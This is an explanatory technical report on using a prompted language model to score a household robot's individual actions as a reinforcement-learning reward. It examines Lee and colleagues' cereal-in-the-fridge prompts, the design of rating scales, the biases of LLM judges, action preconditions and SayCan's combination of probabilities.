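# Using a language model to score a household robot's actions as a reward for reinforcement learning

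## The task, the robot and the learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program learns to make a series of decisions through trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts to collect more reward in future. Somebody has to supply the reward, which is difficult for a household robot. Anyone can check at the end whether the food is in the fridge, but few people could write down in advance what each step on the way is worth. Since about 2023, researchers have tried using a large language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind chatbots, to evaluate these steps. They describe the task and the robot's surroundings, name one action the robot could take next (a candidate action), and ask how useful it would be. The language model in this role is the scorer, and its raw answer is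 the score. The reward is the number the learning algorithm receives after the researchers have processed the score.

### Putting the cereal away

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble*, trained a simulated robot on 25 household tasks. In one task, the robot has to put the cereal in the fridge, which takes six actions: find wall shelf, grab cereal, find fridge, open fridge, put cereal in fridge, close fridge. The task has two goal conditions, that the cereal is in the fridge and that the fridge is closed. The robot's instruction sometimes spells out the steps and sometimes only hints at the task, as in "Once breakfast is complete, stow the leftovers."

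At each step the robot picks one of 58 actions, which Lee and colleagues made by combining eight behaviours (find, grab, open, close, sit, put, put in, switch on) with the objects in a four-room house. The actions are high-level, so when the robot picks "grab cereal", the simulator handles all the arm movements.

The state is the full description of the house at one moment: where each object is, which doors are open, and what the robot holds. The robot receives only an observation, which here is a list of the objects in view. At the wall shelf, the list contains paper, cereal, wall shelf, mouse, mug, creamy buns and crackers. It doesn't include the fridge, so the robot can't tell from it whether the fridge door is open. Researchers call this partial observability, and it affects the scorer as much as the robot. In Lee and colleagues' example of watering plants, "go to living room" and "go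 to balcony" both sound sensible, but which one is right depends on where the household keeps its flowerpot.

The rule by which the robot chooses actions is its policy, in this case a small neural network. One attempt at the task is an episode. What the policy should maximise is not the next reward but the return, the sum of rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the return after time step $t$ in the standard way:

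$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot receives 1 when both goal conditions hold and 0 at every other step, and $\gamma = 0.99$, as in Lee and colleagues' training. The return of a perfect episode is then $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$ at the start and 1 just before the robot closes the fridge.

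The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return that the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Put the robot in front of the closed fridge with the cereal in its hand, and assume that it makes no mistakes afterwards. Opening the fridge leaves two more actions, so its value is $0.99^2 \approx 0.980$. Wandering off to find the sofa means that the robot must find the fridge again and then open, put and close, which gives $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$. The immediate reward is 0 in both cases. All the information about which action is better sits in $Q$, and the learning algorithm has to work $Q$ out from rewards that arrive later. (A question like "how useful is this action?" sounds, in fact, more like a request for an action value than for a reward.)

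### One reward at the end

A reward that comes only at the end of an episode, for success or failure, is a sparse reward. With 58 actions and six steps, there are $58^6 = 38{,}068{,}692{,}544$ possible action sequences. If only one of them puts the cereal away, a robot that picks actions at random needs that many episodes on average to get its first reward. At one episode per second, that is about 1,200 years. Until then, every episode has a return of zero, whether the robot got five steps right and forgot to close the door or got none right. If each correct action instead earned a reward at once, and the robot could retry from the same situation, it would need at most 58 tries at each of the six steps, or 348 in all.

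The count somewhat overstates the difficulty. Real episodes may run longer than six steps, so the robot can waste a few actions and still succeed, and many of the 58 actions are impossible at any given moment. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so even ten plausible actions per step make a million six-step sequences.

How much the count matters also depends on where the robot's experience comes from. In online reinforcement learning, the robot acts in the environment while it learns, so it has to come across success on its own. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from recorded episodes without acting. This is attractive for physical robots, which can damage themselves and their surroundings while exploring. Lee and colleagues used offline learning. They took one expert demonstration per task and inserted random actions to produce failed attempts, which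 gave them roughly 8,000 recordings, some of them labeled as successes or failures.

Such recordings already contain successes, so the learner does not have to wait 1,200 years for one. But a failure flag on a recording does not show which actions caused the failure, and the learner cannot go back and test a guess. A scorer looks useful here because it can rate every recorded action once, before training starts, and the finished robot then runs without any language model. However, the scorer's mistakes also go into the training data, and the learner gets no new experience that could expose them.

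### Three simulated homes

Nearly all of this work happens in simulators, and the simulators differ in ways that change what a score has to capture.

In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) built six furnished homes in a game engine, with about 357 objects in each, and animated the twelve most common household actions, such as walking, grabbing, opening and switching on. An activity is a short program, such as walking to the television, switching it on, walking to the sofa, sitting down and watching. The original animated character had complete information about the home, and Puig and colleagues left learning inside the simulator to later work. The limited view and the 58 actions described above are therefore Lee and colleagues' additions. So is the test of success, which requires every goal condition of the task to hold. The simulator stores where the fridge is, so "find fridge"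 works at once from anywhere, which is partly why the cereal task is only six steps long.

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives the robot first-person images of 120 indoor scenes and 13 basic actions: five for moving and looking, seven for handling objects, and one for stopping. To pick up a mug, the robot must also mark the mug's pixels in the image. Expert demonstrations average 50 steps. An episode succeeds if the objects' positions and states meet all the goal conditions at the end, and a second measure gives partial credit. For example, if the task is to put a hot slice of potato on the counter and the robot slices the potato and puts a slice there without heating it, it has met two of the four conditions. Random actions succeeded in 0% of episodes, the best trained models of 2019 in less than 5%, and people in 91%. Researchers now often make perception easier. *AgentSpec*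 (2026), for instance, supplements the images with a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres.

ALFWorld turns ALFRED's tasks into a text game. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, replaced the images with sentences that name the furniture and objects in view, and the basic movements with typed commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten kinds of command, including go to, take, open, heat and clean. If a command fails, the game returns "Nothing happens". The standard reward is sparse. *R³L* (2026) describes it as 1.0 for reaching the goal and 0.0 for anything else. Training is about seven times faster in the text game than in the visual simulator, but the game leaves out some physics, so an agent can put a large pot in a small microwave.

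ALFWorld also provides some evidence on sparse rewards. The 2020 team first tried reinforcement learning with a reward only for completing the goal, and the agent made no meaningful progress. This failure can't be attributed to the sparse reward alone, because the agent had to compose each command piece by piece, and by the team's estimate the chance of producing a valid ten-piece command at random was about $7 \times 10^{-44}$. Newer set-ups remove this obstacle. For example, the prompt in *AdaStep* (2026) includes the actions that are admissible at the current step. Sparse rewards can still cause trouble, however. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) describes small language models that kept looking around the room and never got on with the task. To learn, they needed hand-written partial credit: 0.03 for taking an object and 0.25 for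 taking and placing one. Larger models may well need less of this help.

### Four jobs for a language model

A language model can do four jobs in this setting. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature by whether the model serves as agent, planner or source of reward, and divides the last group into models that write reward code and models that output the reward signal.

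A model used as a planner breaks "stow the leftovers" into subgoals, which other software carries out. The best-known example is SayCan, a robot system from 2022. A model used as the policy reads each observation and picks the next action itself. Both uses usually require running the model while the robot works, and Lee and colleagues object to the computation and delay this adds. In the two reward roles, the model only helps with training.

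Reward code is a computer program that calculates the reward from the state. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a task description and had it write 16 candidate reward programs. It trained a policy on each, then gave GPT-4 the best program and a summary of how training had gone, and asked for 16 more. The process ran for five rounds. *Eureka* was tested on 29 simulated tasks, many involving dexterous hands, and its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of them. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write reward code from a stated goal and a compact description of the objects in the environment, and let a user watch the trained robot and comment. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, its policies matched or beat policies trained on expert-written code.

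Code has advantages over a scorer. A person can read it, it returns the same number for the same state every time, and it takes almost no compute to run. But it needs variables to calculate with, such as the distance from a fingertip to an object, and Eureka also needs a simulator in which to try out each candidate. For the cereal task, a programmer with access to the simulator's state could write a decent reward in a few lines, much like the hand-written partial credit in ALFWorld. The case for direct scoring is strongest without that access, when somebody has recordings, the names of the objects in view and many loosely worded instructions, and wants a number for each action.

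*Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) describes systems closely related to direct scoring, the method this report covers. In these systems, a model that can read images gives preferences over recorded behaviour, and researchers train a separate reward function on those preferences. The robot then gets its reward from that function rather than directly from the language model.

### From judging episodes to scoring actions

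Using a prompted model's answer directly as the reward goes back to *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The prompt to GPT-3 had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (as a phrase or a few examples), a text account of what the learning agent had done, and a question about whether the behaviour met the objective. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

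None of their tasks involved a robot. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, the agent had to learn which offers a given user would refuse. GPT-3 needed only one example if it came with an explanation; without the explanation, its accuracy in labelling behaviour fell by about 32% on average. In simple two-player matrix games, the researchers gave no examples and only named a goal, such as equality or total welfare. The longest task was a negotiation over books, hats and balls, in which the agent had to learn a versatile, stubborn, competitive or push-over style. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels beat agents trained on a conventional reward model, which used the same three examples, by 46% on average, and fell only 4% short of agents trained on the true reward. Across all the experiments, the average gain over the baselines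 was 35%.

These results come from a model that is now several generations old, so its labelling errors are a poor guide to those of current models. The basic finding still holds, which is that a prompted model's answers can serve as a reward function and an agent will learn from them.

For the cereal task, however, having a language model judge the whole episode would add little, because the simulator can already check whether the cereal is in the fridge. The model would provide the same sparse reward with extra errors. Kwon and colleagues needed to judge whole episodes because their objectives depended on more than one action. For example, a negotiator is versatile if it never repeats a proposal, which can't be judged from a single proposal.

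Scoring each action produces six scores per episode instead of one. The judge of a whole episode can see the outcome, but the scorer of an action has to estimate, from a partial view, whether the action will help. Some recent systems make this easier. *RLAnything* (2026), for example, evaluates one ALFWorld step at a time, and its reward model's prompt includes the observation that followed the action. Lee and colleagues' scorer didn't have that observation, and gave each action a whole number from −2 to 2 based on the instruction, the actions so far and the objects in view. The right score for an action also depends on when the robot takes it. "Close fridge" is correct at step six but would undo the robot's work at step five, when it is still holding the cereal.

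## Writing the rubric and choosing the scale

A prompt turns an ordinary language model into a scorer. Lee and colleagues published four of their scoring prompts, which show how a rubric works and how easily it can go wrong.

### The prompt, part by part

The simplest prompt begins with a role. The model is to answer as a robot that works in a house, rates how much an action helps with a task, and points out relevant objects. Next comes the rubric, which defines the kind of action that belongs to each score. Three of the four prompts share one rubric, and the fourth has its own:

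| Score | Shared rubric | Rubric of the fourth prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The action that should come next, given the completed ones | The one action that is crucial now and brings immediate benefit |
| 1 | An action that indirectly performs or supports that next action | An important or preparatory step |
| 0 | An action on a visible object that makes no difference to the task | An action with little bearing on the goal |
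| −1 | A search for an object unrelated to the task | An action that wastes time, indirectly gets in the way, or is impossible at the moment |
| −2 | An action that is impossible at the moment | An action that directly interferes with the goal |

Two rules about which actions are impossible follow the shared rubric. After them are five slots for the task, the available actions, the actions completed so far, the visible objects, and the objects in the robot's hand. The completed actions and held objects show how far the robot has got, and so whether it is time for an action like "close fridge".

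The prompt ends with an answer format and a two-part question: how many points is this action worth, and which visible objects matter for the task? Each answer goes on its own line. Lee and colleagues use the second answer to check whether the scorer has interpreted the scene correctly. The other three prompts add demonstrations, which are worked examples with the answers filled in. One of these prompts also includes the reasoning behind the answers.

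### Two faults in the cereal example

The demonstration with reasoning shows the cereal task just after the "find wall shelf" step. The robot holds nothing and sees the cereal, some creamy buns and five other objects, but not the fridge. The reasoning first sorts the actions into four groups. The five remaining steps, including "find fridge", count as related to the task, "grab creamy buns" as having no effect, the other "find" actions as unrelated, and the rest as impossible. "Grab cereal" then gets a score of 2, "grab creamy buns" gets 0, and fourteen "find" actions get −1. None of the actions gets 1. The others, 42 if the list contains all 58 actions, get −2.

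The first fault is that the fourteen include "find fridge". The demonstration has just listed that action as related to the task, and the rubric reserves −1 for unrelated searches. A scorer that imitates this example could well mark down "find fridge" one step later, when the robot is holding the cereal and should go to the fridge.

A score of −1 for "find fridge" is defensible at this moment. Suppose again that the only reward is 1 at the end, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot makes no later mistakes. Grabbing the cereal leaves four more actions, so its value is $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$. If the robot goes to the fridge empty-handed, it has to come back to the shelf and start again, which leaves six actions and a value of $0.99^6 \approx 0.941$. Going to the sofa has the same value. The stated reason for the −1 is still wrong, because the rubric has no level for a useful action at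 the wrong time.

The same calculation suggests that −2 may be too low for an impossible action. If the action fails and changes nothing, it wastes one step and has a value of $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$. That is higher than the value of the trip to the sofa, yet the shared rubric scores it one point lower.

The second fault, which appears only when one compares the prompts, is that they give different numbers to the same judgement. The robot cannot open the fridge just after "find wall shelf", so a scorer that follows every rubric perfectly gives "open fridge" −2 under three of the prompts and −1 under the fourth. A vote among the prompts would count this as a disagreement. The number −2 also has two meanings, since in the fourth prompt it stands for real harm, such as closing the fridge while the cereal is still in the robot's hand. The rubric shared by the other three prompts has no level for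 that action, which is possible, isn't a search, and does affect the task.

Both problems come partly from using a single scale to rate whether the robot can do something and whether it should. A cleaner design would ask about feasibility in a separate yes-or-no question and use the scale only for usefulness.

### Order, distance and the meaning of zero

On an ordinal scale, a 2 is better than a 1 and a 1 is better than a 0, but the steps between them need not be the same size. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the steps are equal. Rating scales made of verbal levels are ordinal at best. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) treat them as ordinal in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* because nothing guarantees equal distances between the points.

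Reinforcement learning needs an interval scale because the return is a sum. If one pair of actions scores 2 and 0 and another scores 1 and 1, both total 2, so they count as equally good (ignoring the discount). If the top level were worth 3 instead of 2, with the same description and in the same order, the first pair would total 3 and count as better. Adding the 0, 1 and 2 scores therefore treats the gap from 0 to 1 as equal to the gap from 1 to 2, although nobody measured either. Lee and colleagues also add up step rewards when they compare a whole episode with its success label. They divide the sum by the largest possible total, so six scores of 2 come to 12/12 = 1.

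The rubric also needs to define zero. On a scale from harmful to helpful, zero is the neutral midpoint, but on a scale of progress it is the lowest score and means no progress. The position of zero affects how people answer survey questions. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which respondents used the lower half of a scale less often when its ends were numbered −5 and +5 instead of 0 and 10, although the words at both ends were the same.

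Language models react in a similar way. Jo and colleagues had five 2026 models rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. They used 16 scales, including −2 to 2 and 1 to 5. On decimal scales with negative numbers, the models put 47% to 52% of the comments in the most toxic third of the scale. Without negative numbers, they put only 12% to 22% there. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", although the instructions gave that meaning to the lowest number on the scale.

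*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten reasoning models with human raters and found the same tendency. When the models rated toxicity from −3 to 3, their scores were too high by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a 1-to-7 scale. Longer prompts that explained each level reduced the error.

Scores for sentiment, which runs from negative to positive, were much steadier than scores for toxicity, which has no opposite. Changing one feature of the scale moved 8% to 10% of the film reviews scored for sentiment into a different third, compared with 29% to 40% of the comments scored for toxicity. This suggests that a signed scale suits a robot's actions if the negative levels mean harm, as they mostly do in Lee and colleagues' fourth prompt. A scale that starts at 0 is safer for estimating progress.

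### From yes or no to a hundred points

The simplest scale has two levels, for whether or not an action makes progress. *RLAnything* uses this scale in ALFWorld, where the reward model reasons about a step and then outputs 1 for progress or −1 for an error or no progress. Two levels are easy to define and hard to misread, but they cannot show that one useful action is better than another. *RLAnything* averages three answers per step, so the result can be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. The middle values reflect disagreement among the three answers, which is not quite the same as how useful the step was. Judging a step is still hard with only two levels. A 14-billion-parameter model labelled 47.0% of the steps correctly before training and 56.4% after it.

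Yes-or-no judges can also be biased towards yes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models check answers to difficult exam questions against the known solutions. The models were right 96.5% of the time. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. A robot learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, so wrongly accepting an action is the more damaging error, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show how common it is.

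A three-level scale (good, neutral, bad) separates harmless actions from harmful ones. Lafite-RL, a 2023 method that Lee and colleagues use for comparison, uses this scale. A five-level scale can also distinguish the next step from a supporting one, but each additional level needs a definition that doesn't overlap with those of its neighbours.

An estimate of progress from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 rates the situation rather than the action, so the action's reward is the change in the estimate. If the cereal task is scored at 17 after the first step and 33 after the second, then "grab cereal" was worth 16. This is possible offline because recordings contain the observation after each action. But each reward depends on two estimates and is affected by the errors in both. The scale may also be less fine than it looks, since Jo and colleagues found that models' scores cluster at the midpoint and at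 whole numbers.

The last option is to ask the model which of two actions is better instead of asking for a score. Choosing between "grab cereal" and "find fridge" is easier than assigning points to "find fridge", and there is no zero point to confuse the model. But the answers only rank the actions, so the designer still has to train a reward function that turns these preferences into numbers. There are also 1,653 possible pairs among 58 actions, although a sensible design would ask about only a few of them.

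Experiments differ on which scale length works best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to rate 150 items from six text benchmarks on three scales. Agreement between the average human and the average model (1 is perfect) was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10, and 0.840 on 0 to 100. On one benchmark, a set of chatbot conversations, the 0-to-10 scale gave the highest agreement.

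Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a small advantage for finer scales. Their models' ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.44 points with the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales, and by 0.55 with the two seven-point scales. One of the seven-point scales was the signed scale that caused problems in rating toxicity, so the scales differed in more than their number of points. These results don't make a strong case against a five-point scale, and for a robot's scorer, having clear levels probably matters more than how many there are.

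### Labels, direction and order

Changing the order or labels of a rubric's levels can change a language model's scores, which would not happen if the model really followed the levels' descriptions. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five models and about 5,400 chatbot responses. Listing the levels in descending or random order changed 19% to 28% of the scores from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, depending on the dataset. Replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals changed 16% to 23%. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, descending order changed up to 46% of its scores.

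Adding a reference answer labelled with a score of 5 had a larger effect, changing about 46% of GPT-4o's scores. The team began studying this after noticing that a single worked example in a prompt for judging financial advice shifted the scores of unrelated answers. The demonstrations in prompts like Lee and colleagues', where the first awards a 2 to "grab cereal", may shift scores in the same way.

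Some of these changes must be noise, because language models don't always repeat their own scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated this noise from the effect of reversing the scale. Seven models rated texts from five benchmarks twice with the same rubric, and once with the numbers reversed so that 1 meant excellent. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B's scores matched 97.7% of the time with the same rubric, but only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%, so most of its inconsistency was noise. In 30 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the reversal reduced agreement by more than two percentage points beyond the noise.

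Newer or larger models are not always less sensitive to the reversal. GPT-5.4 was much less sensitive than the older GPT-4o-mini on all five benchmarks, but Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters was more sensitive than the 27-billion version on four of them. Jo and colleagues found that detailed rubrics left the effect of the scale almost unchanged, and that more reasoning reduced it only slightly.

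A level's position in the list affects how often a model chooses it. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the five levels so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A model with no position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B was biased toward the first. For most of the six models, the bias was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. When the researchers averaged scores from prompts with different orders, the first three orders gave about two-thirds of the possible improvement.

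All these experiments used summaries, stories, comments, reviews and chatbot answers. None asked a model to rate a robot's action, so the percentages don't carry over. An action like "grab cereal" may be easier to score than a mediocre summary, in which case the wording of the scale would matter less. A researcher can check by scoring a few hundred recorded steps twice with the same prompt and once with the scale reversed. If reversing the scale changes the scores more than repeating the prompt does, the researcher can use Kim and colleagues' remedy of converting the reversed score back and averaging it with the normal one.

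### Reading the score from the answer

The scorer answers in text, so a program has to find the number in it. The usual method is to set a format and search for a keyword. With Lee and colleagues' format, the program can look for the word "Score" and read the whole number after it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff instead request a JSON object, which software can read directly.

If the program that reads the score overlooks the minus sign, −2 becomes 2 and the worst action is scored as the best. A program that takes the first number it finds will also fail on the reasoning prompt, because the example answer goes through the levels from 2 downwards, and a model imitating it will write "2 points" whatever the action. It is safer to require a labelled score at the end and reject anything outside −2 to 2.

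If the model gives no valid score, the researcher can ask again, leave the item out or fill in a default. Kim and colleagues left out items without a valid score in every run, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a recorded episode the learner needs a reward for each step. In the cereal demonstration, 56 of the 58 actions score below 0, so filling in 0 after a failed answer would make almost any action look better than it is. The researcher can avoid this problem by asking again and dropping the recording if that fails too.

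A different method uses the probabilities behind the answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$, the weighted mean is:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s=-2}^{2} s \, p(s)$$

Suppose that for one action the model gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40 to the scores from −2 to 2. The weighted mean is −0.10 − 0.10 + 0 + 0.30 + 0.80 = 0.90. For a second action, the model gives 0.10 to a score of 1 and 0.90 to a score of 2, so the weighted mean is 1.90. A program that reads only the most likely score records a 2 for both actions, so the reward doesn't reflect the difference between them.

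The method requires the model's token probabilities, which not all providers reveal. A negative score may take two tokens, a minus sign and a digit, and then the first token doesn't distinguish −1 from −2. Using the labels 1 to 5 and subtracting 3 afterwards solves this, though the new labels may shift the scores. Like any arithmetic on scores, the weighted mean also assumes that adjacent scores are equally far apart.

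When the probabilities aren't available, the researcher can have the model answer several times with some randomness and average the scores. In Xu and colleagues' tests on stories, this raised the correlation between Qwen3.5-9B's scores and human ratings from 0.22 to 0.31, but the correlation barely rose for the other five models.

### One action per query or all together

With Lee and colleagues' prompts, the scorer rates one action at a time, so rating all 58 actions in one situation with five prompts takes 290 queries. Asking for a full list of scores would take five queries and let the scorer compare the actions, which might help it reserve the score of 2 for a single best action. The list saves no queries if a recording needs a score only for the action the robot took.

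Scoring all the actions in one list also adds sources of error. The model may skip an action or match scores to the wrong actions, and an action's position in the list may affect its score. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who asked models to rate one text on four or six criteria in the same prompt and varied the order of the criteria. The order had a detectable effect in 58 of 60 tests, and in the worst case it moved the average score for one criterion by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Rating a summary on several criteria differs from scoring a robot's actions, but a shift that large would be enough to reverse the order of many actions with neighbouring scores. If scoring each action separately costs too much, shuffling the list and averaging the scores over a few orders is a sensible precaution.

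## Telling the model what the robot can see and do

An action can be right for the task and still be impossible at the moment. "Open fridge" is a step in the cereal task, but a robot standing at the wall shelf can't do it. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem. A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot can't operate one.

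A precondition is something that must be true before the robot can carry out an action. A language model can draw on general facts about fridges, but it has no information about where this robot is standing or what it is holding unless the prompt includes it. The prompts by Lee and colleagues therefore list the visible objects, which the robot can act on now; the objects in its hand, which it can put down; and the completed actions. The completed actions are the prompt's only evidence about other preconditions, such as whether the fridge door is open.

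### Two rules and what they miss

Three of the four published prompts spell out two rules. The robot can't grab, put, open, close, sit on or switch on an object that isn't visible, and it can't close anything unless the completed actions include an "open" action. "Find" is exempt from the visibility rule, since its purpose is to bring an object into view. The rules cover only some of the preconditions in the cereal task:

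| Action | What must be true | What the two rules check |
|---|---|---|
| Grab cereal | Cereal within reach, a hand free | Cereal visible |
| Open fridge | Fridge within reach and closed | Fridge visible |
| Put cereal in fridge | Cereal in hand, fridge within reach and open | Objects visible |
| Close fridge | Fridge within reach and open | Fridge visible, some earlier "open" action |

The rule about closing uses the robot's past actions as evidence of whether the door is open. This fails if somebody left the fridge open before the episode began. After putting the cereal in, the robot should close the door, but the list contains no "open" action, so a scorer that follows the rule gives −2 to the last step of the task. The rule can also be too lenient because, as worded, it doesn't require the robot to have opened the same object. Opening the microwave is enough to permit "close fridge".

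Failed actions cause a similar problem. Suppose the robot drops the cereal while trying to grab it, but the software still adds "grab cereal" to the completed actions. The scorer might detect the error because the list of held objects is empty. If the robot fails to open the fridge and the software lists that action as completed, however, nothing in the prompt contradicts the list, and the scorer will probably give a 2 to "put cereal in fridge" while the door is still shut. Offline data make this more likely. Lee and colleagues produced failed attempts by inserting random actions, which are often impossible, so a list of everything the robot attempted could include many actions that changed nothing. In ALFWorld, a designer can leave out any command that returned "Nothing happens".

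A better solution is to give the scorer the current state of each object instead of making it work out the state from past actions. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for language models that control household robots, describes each object in VirtualHome as open or closed, on or off, and plugged in or unplugged, and records whether a character is sitting or lying. Adding "fridge: open" to the prompt would resolve both fridge problems if the simulator or a sensor can supply that information.

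Scorers also break rules that are in the prompt. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the instruction is to enjoy a fruit snack on the couch, the robot has done nothing yet, and the only visible object is a picture frame. "Grab apple" is impossible, but it scored 2, 1, −2, −2 and 2 under the five prompts. The apple's close fit with the task seems to have outweighed the visibility rule. The main experiments used Gemini 1.0 Pro, from 2023, and a current model would probably apply such a simple rule more reliably.

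### Do language models know the preconditions?

If the prompt doesn't state a precondition, the scorer has to supply it from general knowledge. *Embodied Agent Interface* tests this knowledge. The language model receives a list of possible object states and must write the preconditions and effects of each action in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. For "close fridge", the correct precondition would be that the fridge is open, and the correct effect would be that it is closed.

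*Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) ran the VirtualHome version of this test on two models with 7 billion parameters, openPangu-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Precision, the share of a model's answers that are correct, was 12.34% for one model and 25.77% for the other. With the paper's proposed method, precision rose to 56.38% and 57.59%. Some of the errors may come from the notation, because the test requires a strict format, and much larger models should do better. Still, the results suggest that using a small open model as the scorer to save money is risky.

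The designer can avoid much of the risk by writing the preconditions down once. Lee and colleagues' 58 actions come from eight behaviours, so eight definitions would cover them all. A language model could draft the definitions, a person could correct them, and a program could check the preconditions at every step.

### Impossible now or useless

At the wall shelf, "open fridge" is a wrong choice because the robot can't do it yet, although it will have to later. The robot can "grab creamy buns" immediately, but that choice is also wrong because it doesn't help with the task. Asking about feasibility separately makes it possible to record this difference. If the designer later discovers that the object list was wrong, only the feasibility answers need to be redone.

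Lee and colleagues give impossible actions a low score. This requires no extra software and gives the learner a clear signal to avoid the action. But the scorer has to detect that the action is impossible, and in the apple example it failed to do so with three of the five prompts.

Another option is to remove impossible actions before scoring. In the cereal demonstration, 42 of the 58 actions are impossible, so rating each of the remaining 16 with five prompts would take 80 queries instead of 290. Lee and colleagues compare their robot with systems that limit or check actions while choosing them. LLM-Planner builds its candidate actions from the objects in view. ProgPrompt, which writes plans as program code, receives the correct preconditions and checks them before acting.

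A program applies the same rule every time, but it depends on correct input. If the object detector misses the cereal, the program deletes "grab cereal", and the scorer never rates the right action. Recordings may also contain impossible actions that the robot tried. Those steps need a reward too, and the designer could give them a small fixed penalty. Applying the same filter when the trained robot acts would also be wise, since the robot may otherwise choose an action it learned nothing about.

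Both treatments assume that an action is either possible or impossible. A physical robot's grasp, however, may succeed seven times out of ten, and a learned estimate of success can represent that probability.

### SayCan's two probabilities

Ahn and colleagues' SayCan system gave a one-armed wheeled robot a set of trained skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, supplied a probability for each skill. The researchers wrote the request as a dialogue in which the robot answers "I would: 1." and calculated how likely PaLM was to continue with each skill's name, rather than asking it to rate the skills.

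The second number came from a value function, which estimates the return that the robot can expect. The reward was 1 if a skill succeeded and 0 if it failed. Without discounting, the expected return is then simply the probability of success, so a skill that works nine times out of ten from the current position has a value of 0.9. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

$$p(\text{progress}) \propto p(\text{success} \mid \text{state}, \text{skill}) \times p(\text{skill} \mid \text{instruction})$$

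The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and a successful one makes progress with the probability the language model assigned to it.

The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a case where the language model favours "pick up the sponge" although the robot can't do that yet. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation corrects the choice:

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Product |
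|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

After the robot finds a sponge, the software adds that skill to the dialogue and repeats the calculation with new probabilities. The process ends when "done" has the highest product. SayCan adds a skill to the dialogue even if the robot failed to carry it out, so it has the same weakness as a list of completed actions that includes failures. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system may lack the feedback it needs after a skill fails.

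Human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. Without the value functions, 67% of the plans were correct. The difference was largest for 11 instructions whose tasks began at different stages of completion, so that the right next step depended on the robot's situation. SayCan planned seven of these correctly (64%) with the value functions and two (18%) without them.

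Those results are from 2022, and a current language model would plan better. But a better language model doesn't necessarily help with feasibility. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, a weaker model, lowered the overall share of correct plans from 84% to 70% but left it at 64% on the 11 situation-dependent tasks. Most failures on those tasks came from wrong estimates of success.

SayCan's formula multiplies two numbers, so it needs some care if one of them is a score that can be negative. A score of 2 multiplied by a 0.05 chance of success gives 0.1, which is sensible for a good action that will almost certainly fail. With the same chance of success, a score of −2 gives −0.1, so a harmful action is rated as nearly neutral. This is reasonable because a failed attempt usually does no harm, but it ignores the wasted step. A small fixed penalty per step would account for that.

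Training the value functions also takes many attempts at each skill. Lee and colleagues included SayCan in their comparison but considered such training too difficult in VirtualHome, so they used object data to narrow down the actions instead. The substitution probably made little difference, since an action in the simulator normally works if its preconditions hold.

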